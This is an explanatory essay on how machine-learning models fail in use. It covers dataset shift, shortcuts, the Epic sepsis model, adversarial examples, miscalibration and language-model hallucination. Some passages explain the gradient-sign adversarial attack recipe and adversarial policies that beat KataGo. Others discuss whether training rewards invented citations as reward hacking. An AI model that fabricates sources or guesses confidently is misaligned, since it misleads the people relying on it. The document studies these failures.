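When a new disease produces familiar symptoms, the probability of each diagnosis given those symptoms, *P*(*y*|*x*), changes. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an automatic sepsis alarm in April 2020, after Covid-19 had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Training on more data from 2019 would not have helped, because those data would have reflected the old relationship.

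### The same test in two clinics

A change in *P*(*y*) alone can make a good test nearly useless. Take a test that flags 80% of sick people (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy people (its specificity). Among 1,000 patients at a clinic where 20% are sick, the test flags 160 of the 200 sick people and 80 of the 800 healthy people. A positive result is therefore right in 160 of 240 cases, or 67%.

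At a clinic where 2% of 1,000 patients are sick, the same test flags 16 of the 20 sick patients and 98 of the 980 healthy ones. Only 16 of the 114 positive results, or 14%, are correct, even though neither the test nor the disease has changed.

This shift is the easiest one to correct. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 0.8/0.1 = 8, so a clinic that knows its own rate of disease can calculate the odds for a patient who tests positive. Odds of 1 to 4 become 2 to 1, and odds of 1 to 49 become about 1 to 6. The correction assumes that the disease looks the same in both clinics, but often it doesn't, because a clinic that sees less of a disease may also see milder cases, which are harder to detect.

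### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) report a clear case in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*. They trained neural networks on chest X-rays from American hospitals and tested them on X-rays from hospitals that were not in the training data.

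A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health in Maryland had an AUROC of 0.93 on new images from those two places, but 0.82 on images from Indiana. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen sick patient than to a randomly chosen healthy one. A coin toss would have an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect model would have 1.

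Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai images and about 1% of the NIH images. The researchers also found that a network could identify an image's hospital more than 99.9% of the time. Images carry many traces of their origin, such as the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. A network could therefore score well by recognising the hospital. Ranking images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.86 on the combined test set.

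Training doesn't stop a model from relying on shortcuts, because any feature that predicts the answer can reduce its error, whether that feature is fluid in the lungs or a metal marker on the X-ray. An ordinary test set doesn't reveal the shortcuts either, because it comes from the same hospitals and contains them too. One pneumonia model counted asthma as a sign of low risk because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more intensively. The damage varies, though. Performance fell significantly at the outside hospital in three of the five comparisons that Zech and colleagues made.

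### Models that tie in testing and differ in use

Even when the data could support a sound model, training may produce an unsound one that scores equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

Models that fit the early data from an epidemic equally well can predict very different peaks. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others a day at first and stays infectious for *D* days. The number of infected people initially grows at a rate of β − 1/*D*, so early case counts determine only that difference. Growth of 0.2 a day fits both β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and β = 0.45 with *D* = 4, but the standard equations put 30% of the population infected at the peak in the first case and 12% in the second. A health ministry with only early counts couldn't tell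 which peak to plan hospital beds for.

The same thing happens with neural networks, which have millions of weights compared with the epidemic model's two parameters. D'Amour and colleagues trained groups of networks with the same design on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The image classifiers in one group were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied more than ten times as much on pixelated versions. Medical models trained this way also performed equally well overall but differed on particular skin types or on images from an unfamiliar camera.

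A hospital that buys one of these models therefore cannot predict from the test score how the model will behave on a new camera. The supplier may not know either, and retraining the model on identical data can change that behavior. It helps to state the extra requirement, such as equal accuracy across cameras, and test for it directly. But someone has to think of the requirement first, which brings back part of the work that learning from examples was supposed to save.

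### Predicting the wrong thing accurately

Developers sometimes train a model to predict a *y* that only stands in for what they care about. American health systems use software to choose patients for extra help, such as additional nursing visits. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*. The software was meant to find the patients who most needed care, but its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost.

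Cost is easy to measure, and sicker people tend to cost more, but the American health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The model reproduced that difference, though race was not among its inputs. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of enrolled patients from 18% to 47%.

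The model predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so a tester who checked its predictions against its own target would have passed it. As with Robodebt, the specification was wrong, but this error was much easier to correct. When the researchers and the manufacturer retrained the model on a target that combined health with cost, the measured bias fell by 84%.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

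Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. Treatment works best early, but the early signs are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software is used for about half of American patients, released the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of the condition. The model may be the most widely used machine-learning model in medicine, and it has had most of the problems above.

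Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model was a logistic regression that scored every patient every 15 minutes. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. Epic's documentation had given a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged patients in 18% of all stays and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It caught 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 patients it flagged.

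Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. It also said the 183 patients might otherwise have been missed.

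The argument about the threshold is weak. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but raised the share of missed cases above 67%, and the AUROC of 0.63 already covers every possible threshold. Finding the 183 patients is a real benefit, although staff would have had to look at thousands of others to do it. Later results support the argument about tuning.

Some of the disagreement came from what counted as sepsis. One of the Michigan researchers said in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he thought too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

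A later study of 77,000 Michigan patients found signs that the model relied on a shortcut. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model ranked patients with sepsis above patients without it 87% of the time when the researchers counted every score during the stay. The figure fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only scores from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Doctors order cultures and antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, and version 1 of the model used antibiotics as an input. A high score therefore partly reflected the doctors' suspicion, which made the model look accurate but gave doctors little new information.

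The Epic sepsis model's performance also varied between hospitals. Patel and colleagues pooled results from 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65, with a range from 0.54 to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in the hospitals that most need a warning, those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several diseases.

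### What the revised version improved

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It consists of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it. It predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on signs of infection together with failing organs. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, Epic said this definition did not exist when it developed the first model. Hospitals can retrain version 2 on their own records.

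In an early independent test on 35,076 visits to an emergency department, Currey and Tarabichi (2025) found that version 2 of the sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for version 1. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 227,091 visits and stays in four health systems. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) covered 198,494 visits and stays at nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the model without local retraining on 31,951 hospitalizations near Boston.

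| Study | Version | AUROC per stay | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, when the model catches about 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 2, adjusted to each site | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2, trained on local data | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, not adjusted | 0.86 | 14.5% |

Version 2 performed better than version 1 at all four sites that ran both, and it seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis), the AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. Dutta and colleagues found no drop when they cut off the scores at the first culture or antibiotic order. But the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they cut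 off the scores at the first lactate order, so version 2 may still depend partly on doctors' suspicions.

Most alarms are still false, again because sepsis is rare. It occurred in about 3% of stays in all three studies, and a moderately better model cannot remove this problem. The sites also needed very different alarm thresholds. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to raise an alarm at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could wait until 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

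The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis before the model had a usable score, because Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of the cases there.

A sepsis model's measured accuracy also depends on how sepsis is defined, so a hospital has to specify a definition when it asks how accurate the model is. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three official definitions, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. More than twice as many cases met the broadest definition as met the strictest.

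Most studies judge each hospital stay by the patient's highest score, but nurses see alerts one at a time. In their preprint, Tuttle and colleagues judged the scores hour by hour instead. The AUROC dropped from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, a common way to reduce alerts, lowered the AUROC to 0.53, apparently because early false alarms suppressed later correct ones. The other two studies found much higher AUROCs for individual scores, between 0.75 and 0.86 when they looked 4 to 12 hours ahead. The lack of local training may explain part of the difference, and so may the method, since averaging over separate hours gives a model no credit for the fact that most sepsis appears soon after arrival.

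None of the 2026 studies examined whether the alerts save lives. Dutta and colleagues mention one before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced an alert based on the model. They consider the study prone to bias, partly because staff who are looking for sepsis also record milder cases. According to Epic's figures, more than 100 organizations were still using version 1 in August 2025, which is hard to justify given the comparison above.

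### A small step in the wrong direction

Trained models can fail even on inputs that look ordinary. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* that tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to people, could make a network misclassify it. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple recipe in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight, then moves the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker computes how the loss changes with each pixel, then moves the pixels so that the loss rises:

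*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*)

Here ∇ₓ*L*, the gradient, lists how much each pixel affects the loss, and ε is the size of the step. In their example, a network labelled a picture as a panda with 58% confidence. After a step of 0.007, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, it labelled the picture as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

Small changes to an image's pixels can have a large combined effect because there are so many of them. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose a simple logistic model gives each value a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker shifts every value by 0.007 in the direction that raises the log-odds, the log-odds rise by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007, or about 10.5, which is enough to move a probability from 0.5% to 99.5%. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the log-odds by about 0.03, so a model that tolerates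 camera noise can still be vulnerable to a deliberate attack.

Attacks also work on physical objects. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2018). A research classifier misclassified it as a speed-limit sign in about 85% of the video frames. No real car used this classifier, and a real car's software would combine many frames with a map and data from other sensors.

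The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks during training and fit the model to resist them. For some networks, researchers can prove that no change below a given size alters the answer. But progress has been slow. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached a record 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, while undefended networks get about 99% of the unaltered pictures right. They extrapolated that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% even with vastly more computing power. People also did no better than about 90% on the attacked pictures, some of which had come to look like something else.

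For most hospital models, this danger is smaller than distribution shift because it requires someone who wants the model to give a wrong answer. It matters more where someone could profit from the error, as in insurance claims, or wants to cause harm.

### Confidence in the wrong answers

A wrong answer does less damage when it comes with a warning. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with the share of answers that are right, so that of all the cases to which it gives a 70% risk, 70% turn out positive. To measure this, testers usually sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

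ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *n*) · |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

where *n* is the number of predictions and *n*ᵦ the number in bin *b*. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions with 90% confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 with 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The first bin is off by 0.1 and the second by nothing, so the ECE is 0.05.

Dutta and colleagues' best result for the Epic model was also an ECE of 0.05. That is an average error of 5 percentage points, which is larger than the average risk, since only 2.9% of the stays involved sepsis. A model that gave every patient a risk of 2.9% would have had an ECE of about zero but been useless, so calibration has to be read together with a measure such as AUROC. Dutta and colleagues also warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, though a busy doctor could easily assume it does.

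Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) showed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the networks of that time were badly overconfident. On a standard image test, one network had an expected calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, of about 17%. Temperature scaling reduced this to about 1% by dividing the network's raw scores by a single number, chosen on held-out data, before turning them into probabilities.

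Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence using held-out data, so it depends on that data resembling later cases. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by making images increasingly blurred or distorted. Accuracy fell and calibration got worse, even in networks that temperature scaling had calibrated well on clean images. The networks' confidence was therefore least reliable on the images they misclassified most often.

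One reason is that a model can make extreme predictions for inputs far from its training data. Logistic regression, for example, calculates the log-odds as a weighted sum of the inputs, and this sum can grow more extreme as the inputs move further from the training data. Suppose a model adds 0.5 to the log-odds for each degree of body temperature, and a nurse types 384 instead of 38.4. The error adds about 173 to the log-odds, and the model reports a risk of practically 100%. It doesn't flag the input as unfamiliar unless its developers add a separate test for that.

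### How amateurs beat superhuman Go programs

Researchers have used the board game Go to test whether these weaknesses disappear once a model becomes good enough, because the best Go programs play far better than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat this opponent. Its main strategy was to let KataGo form a ring around a small group of its own stones, then slowly encircle that ring. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play.

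KataGo learned by playing against itself, so its training games were between strong players with similar habits, who rarely build these rings. Training improves average performance over the positions that arise in such games, and by that measure KataGo was superhuman. An opponent can still look for positions where it plays badly.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to defend KataGo: training it on examples of the attack, training it through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and using a different type of neural network. The defences stopped some of the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won about four in five games or more against each defended program, mostly with new variants of the ring. It seems unwise to assume that a driving system has no such flaws when one this simple survives in a game with fixed rules,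 perfect information and unlimited practice.

### What larger models and broader data have changed

Much of this evidence comes from early image networks, which failed when a picture looked unusual. Later networks do much better. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example, CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. On ImageNet, a standard photograph test, CLIP and an older network trained on ImageNet itself both scored 76%. On sketches of the same objects, the older network scored 25% and CLIP 60%. On photographs that other researchers had selected because they fooled earlier networks, the older network scored 3% and CLIP 77%.

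Training on broad data helps mainly because fewer inputs are then new to the model. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the newest image models at the time were more accurate and better calibrated than those of 2017, including on distorted images. General-purpose models in 2026 have trained on far more material than CLIP did, so a network failing to recognise a sketch or an overturned bus is an outdated example of current limits.

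Training on more data helps most when *P*(*x*), the distribution of inputs, changes. A model cannot learn from more data how common a disease is in one particular clinic this month, and it could not have learned from 2019 records what a fever would indicate in April 2020. A larger dataset or model also does not correct a wrongly chosen target. Shortcuts have persisted in medical imaging, where Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization*, found that disease classifiers relied on traces of a patient's age, sex and race. Corrections that made a model fair at one hospital often failed to make it fair at others.

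Many deployed models are also much smaller than the largest ones. Version 2 of the Epic model uses 66 inputs from the hospital record, and its main improvement came with better-chosen training data and local adjustment. Researchers have begun to add language models that read doctors' notes, which may help, although doctors also record their suspicions in those notes.

### Where trained models are dependable

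Statistical models do very well when the data stay the same, the answer is clear and there are many cases, as in reading handwritten numbers on bank cheques. People write digits in much the same way from year to year, every cheque has one correct amount, and the account holder has a good reason to complain about an error. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes a system that read millions of cheques a day in American banks. On business cheques it read 82% correctly, misread 1% and passed the other 17% to a person. No expert ever wrote rules for recognising handwritten digits that worked nearly as well.

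Medicine has comparable tasks, such as screening photographs of the retina. Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts whether a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care, has held up better than the company's sepsis model. Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUROC of 0.79 over more than 540,000 stays, almost the same as the 0.80 in Epic's own figures. Results at single sites still ranged from 0.63, in a group of 500 Covid patients, to 0.85.

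What each model predicts probably explains much of the contrast. Hospitals record when a patient dies or moves to intensive care, and there is little dispute about either event, whereas experts disagree about when sepsis begins. High volume also helps, because it lets a hospital check the model against its own patients. A hospital with 2,000 admissions a week, 4% of which end in deterioration, gets about 80 new cases a week. It can detect a serious decline in the model's accuracy within a month or two, while a clinic that sees two cases a year would need decades.

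## Why do generative models state falsehoods fluently?

A statistical model given an unfamiliar case may return a wrong class or number, whereas a generative model may return a wrong paragraph with names, dates and references. Researchers call this a hallucination, meaning a false or unsupported statement that a generative model presents as fact. Hallucinations are hard to notice because they read like the model's correct statements.

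### How a model writes a false sentence

Most of the patterns that make text fluent recur constantly, so a language model learns to predict them well. For example, a date almost always follows "was born on", so the model gives dates nearly all the probability. If the training text repeats a person's birthday many times, one date gets most of that probability. If the text never mentions the birthday, the probability spreads over the whole year, but the software still outputs a date, and the finished sentence looks the same as it would if the model had learned the birthday.

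In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, telling it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn. A model generates each token from the text before it, so if it puts a wrong date in a biography, the rest of the biography will tend to agree with the mistake.

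Generative models produce false references in a similar way. An American case citation gives two parties, a volume, a page, a court and a year, and each element has a predictable form. A model can fill in every element plausibly even if no real case has that citation.

### From mistranslations to invented court cases

Researchers observed the problem well before chatbots. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Lee, Firat and colleagues showed that inserting one extra word into a sentence could make a translation program produce fluent output unrelated to the input.

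In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked people to compare machine-written, one-sentence summaries with the BBC articles they summarised. More than 70% of the summaries contained something the article did not support. The models learned to add facts from training examples in which the reference summary was the article's opening sentence, which often contained facts missing from the rest of the article.

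A reader could check these summaries against the article, but ChatGPT often answers without any source text. Two New York lawyers relied on such answers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. According to Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, their brief cited at least six court decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations. When the court and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm for acting in bad faith.

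Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on fake legal content generated by AI. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* put the total at 129 around May 2025. By 10 October 2026 it had reached 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587.

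These counts do not show that models have become worse, because far more people now use them, judges have learned to look for fake citations, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were accurate. But professionals still cite invented cases after three years of publicity. A Guardian report, quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), describes a senior English prosecutor who cited an invented precedent. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI-generated answer in a web search.

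### Words that nobody spoke

Invented text can also enter a medical record. Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, generates its transcript token by token, so it can produce a likely sentence where the recording contains only silence or noise.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's speech-to-text model Whisper on 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Most transcripts were accurate, but about 1% contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The researchers judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for instance when they added violence to a harmless story. Inventions appeared in 1.7% of transcripts for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others, probably because speakers with aphasia pause for longer.

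If a consultation consisted of 60 segments, each with an independent 1% chance of containing an invention, about 45% of consultations would contain at least one. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that Nabla, whose medical transcription service was based on Whisper, deleted the original recordings for data safety, so doctors could not check the transcripts against them. The study's figures date from 2023, and when the researchers repeated the test that December, most of the recordings that had caused inventions no longer did.

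### The floor under a base model's errors

False statements in the training text cause some hallucinations. But Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that a model that has completed only the first stage of training (a base model) would hallucinate even if every sentence it learned from were true.

Their argument compares writing with an easier job, telling valid text from invalid text. Let *V* be the set of valid texts and *E* the set of plausible errors, and let |*V*| and |*E*| be their sizes. A test consists half of valid texts, in their natural proportions, and half of errors picked at random from *E*. Any language model can serve as the classifier in this test. It labels a text "valid" if the model gives the text a probability above 1/|*E*|, and "invalid" otherwise. The theorem then relates the two error rates:

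(errors in writing) ≥ 2 × (errors in classifying) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated at that threshold.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing how much a classifier's mistake counts in the test and in the model's writing. If the classifier accepts a false text, the model must write that text with a probability above 1/|*E*|, but the text makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so the mistake counts at least twice as much in writing. If the classifier instead rejects valid texts, the proof relies on the model being calibrated, which means it gives the rejected texts about as much total probability as they have in reality. When false texts vastly outnumber valid ones, valid texts can take up only a little of that probability, so most of it goes to false texts.

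For example, suppose the training text never mentions a person's birthday. If the model must name a date, it gives each one a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. It is therefore wrong on half the test. The formula gives the model an error rate when writing of at least 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

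Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a model can get them right in new sentences, but birthdays follow no pattern. The paper uses an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many such facts are missing from a model's training text. If 20 of the last 100 birds that a birdwatcher saw belonged to species she saw only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The errors are mainly on birthdays that are missing from the text, and the facts that appear once are used just to estimate how many are missing.

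Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that did not cover questions or "I don't know" answers. The newer version subtracts several correction terms from the 20%. Apart from δ, these total about 1 percentage point for a billion training examples but 12 for a million.

This floor depends on several assumptions:

- The training text contains no errors. Real text does, which should make matters worse.
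- Each fact is random, so other facts give no clue to it, and it has one right answer with one wording.
- The questions come from the same distribution as the training text.
- The model is roughly calibrated. The first stage of training encourages this, because a model that is off at the threshold could lower its average penalty by rescaling its probabilities.

Later training can break the last assumption. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and outputs "I don't know" for any other question never hallucinates, although it models language poorly. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

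### Why guessing survives later training

Developers train models to admit ignorance, but most tests penalise them for it. Usually a right answer scores one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, so guessing always has a higher average score than admitting ignorance.

Now suppose a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. With a penalty of *L*, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. The right penalty depends on the use. If a wrong drug dose did 99 times as much harm as a right one did good, the threshold would be 99%.

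Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A revised version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), shows how this scoring affects the ranking of two OpenAI models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 21% correctly and 77% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16% correctly and 21% wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it made almost four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini ranked lower because it abstained; when both models were instructed to guess whenever they were unsure, it answered 22% correctly and o4-mini 20%.

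The paper recommends stating the penalty in each question of the main benchmarks, because developers give less attention to separate hallucination tests.

Training on human ratings may also encourage models to invent facts. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that models trained on their ratings learn this preference. A fake reference looks as good as a real one to a rater who does not look it up.

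Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested this idea on open-weight models saved at successive stages of training, using 900 questions about case law, science and medicine. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones, and some had none. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after further training. Asking for citations also raised the rate sharply in the further-trained models, but generally not in the base models.

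This fits the incentive account, but it also fits a simpler explanation. A trained model follows the instruction to supply a source, whereas a base model may continue the text without one. Before running the experiment, Naboulsi had also predicted that the increase would be largest where the incentive to invent a source was strongest, but it was not. The preprint concludes that the incentive explanation is possible but unproven. Proving it would require changing the rewards during training and measuring the result.

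### Objections to the theory and to the word

Training can make a language model more likely to abstain, because "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that a model never chooses between answering and abstaining, since it only computes the next token and will always generate something, so incentives change only the style of its output. The paper describes the mechanism correctly, but GPT-5-mini left 63% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered, which is much more than a difference in style.

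The theory has more trouble explaining invented references, its best-known example. Authors, libraries and other writers mention a published work many times, so few references should appear only once in the training text, and the floor on errors should be low for references. Yet models have often invented them. The *Nature* version acknowledges this and suggests that the network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That may well be right, but then the fact-counting argument does not explain the fake court cases.

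Models can also get things wrong when the right information is available. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reviews evidence that a strong association from training can outweigh a correct but weaker one. In one line of work, models judged whether a statement followed from a given text partly by whether it was familiar from training. For the same reason, a model summarising a leaflet that gives an unusual dose could write the usual dose instead.

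Some researchers hold that hallucination is unavoidable in principle. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a correct answer function on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The two claims are compatible because the proof defines hallucination as any mismatch with the correct answer, which includes "I don't know" even though that isn't a falsehood. For a hospital, the practical question is how many useful answers a model must withhold to avoid giving false ones.

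The word "hallucination" has critics too. It means perceiving something that isn't there, but a language model doesn't perceive anything, as Kalai and colleagues note. The word also suggests an occasional malfunction, although the same process produces both true and false sentences. In *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued for "bullshit", Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without concern for the truth. Others use "confabulation". *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* reserves it for arbitrary answers that change when someone repeats the question, like the three birthdays. That narrower meaning is useful because repeating the question can detect such errors, but "hallucination" is now too common to replace.

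### How often current models do it

The *Nature* paper reports how four leading models answered the SimpleQA questions in February 2026, without web search. It gives each model's share of right answers and a score that subtracts a point for each wrong one. Subtracting the score from the share of right answers gives the error rates below, to within about a percentage point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly |
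|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave about the same number of wrong answers, but Gemini looks about twice as bad in the last column. That column considers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. Gemini got more questions right but almost never abstained on the rest. The last column therefore shows how a model behaves when it lacks the answer, while the "wrong" column shows how many false statements to expect.

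Mixing up these measures can produce alarming figures. AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, calculates its hallucination rate in the same way as the last column. The blog Live in the Future gives rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, all models from 2026. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, and 86% of the remaining 43% is 37% of the total, or about 0.65 false answers for every right one. The blog instead divides 86% by 57% and concludes that the model gives 1.5 false answers for every right one, but the two percentages cannot be shares of the same questions because they add up to more than 100%.

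Error rates with web search are much lower, although they come from different questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a major factual error in 4.8% of answers from the reasoning version of GPT-5, with browsing on and prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT use. The rate for its predecessor o3 was 22%. The gap between 4.8% and the 44% in the table can't all be credited to search, because SimpleQA was built from questions that an earlier model had got wrong, and most everyday questions are easier. OpenAI also used its own model to grade the answers.

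Benchmarks also disagree because they define and count hallucinations differently. Some count each false claim, and others count each answer that contains one. Some treat a real source that does not support the claim as a hallucination, and others only check whether the source exists. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* concludes that no widely accepted measure captures all of this. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the questions, the denominator and the tools the model could use.

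### What the remedies leave behind

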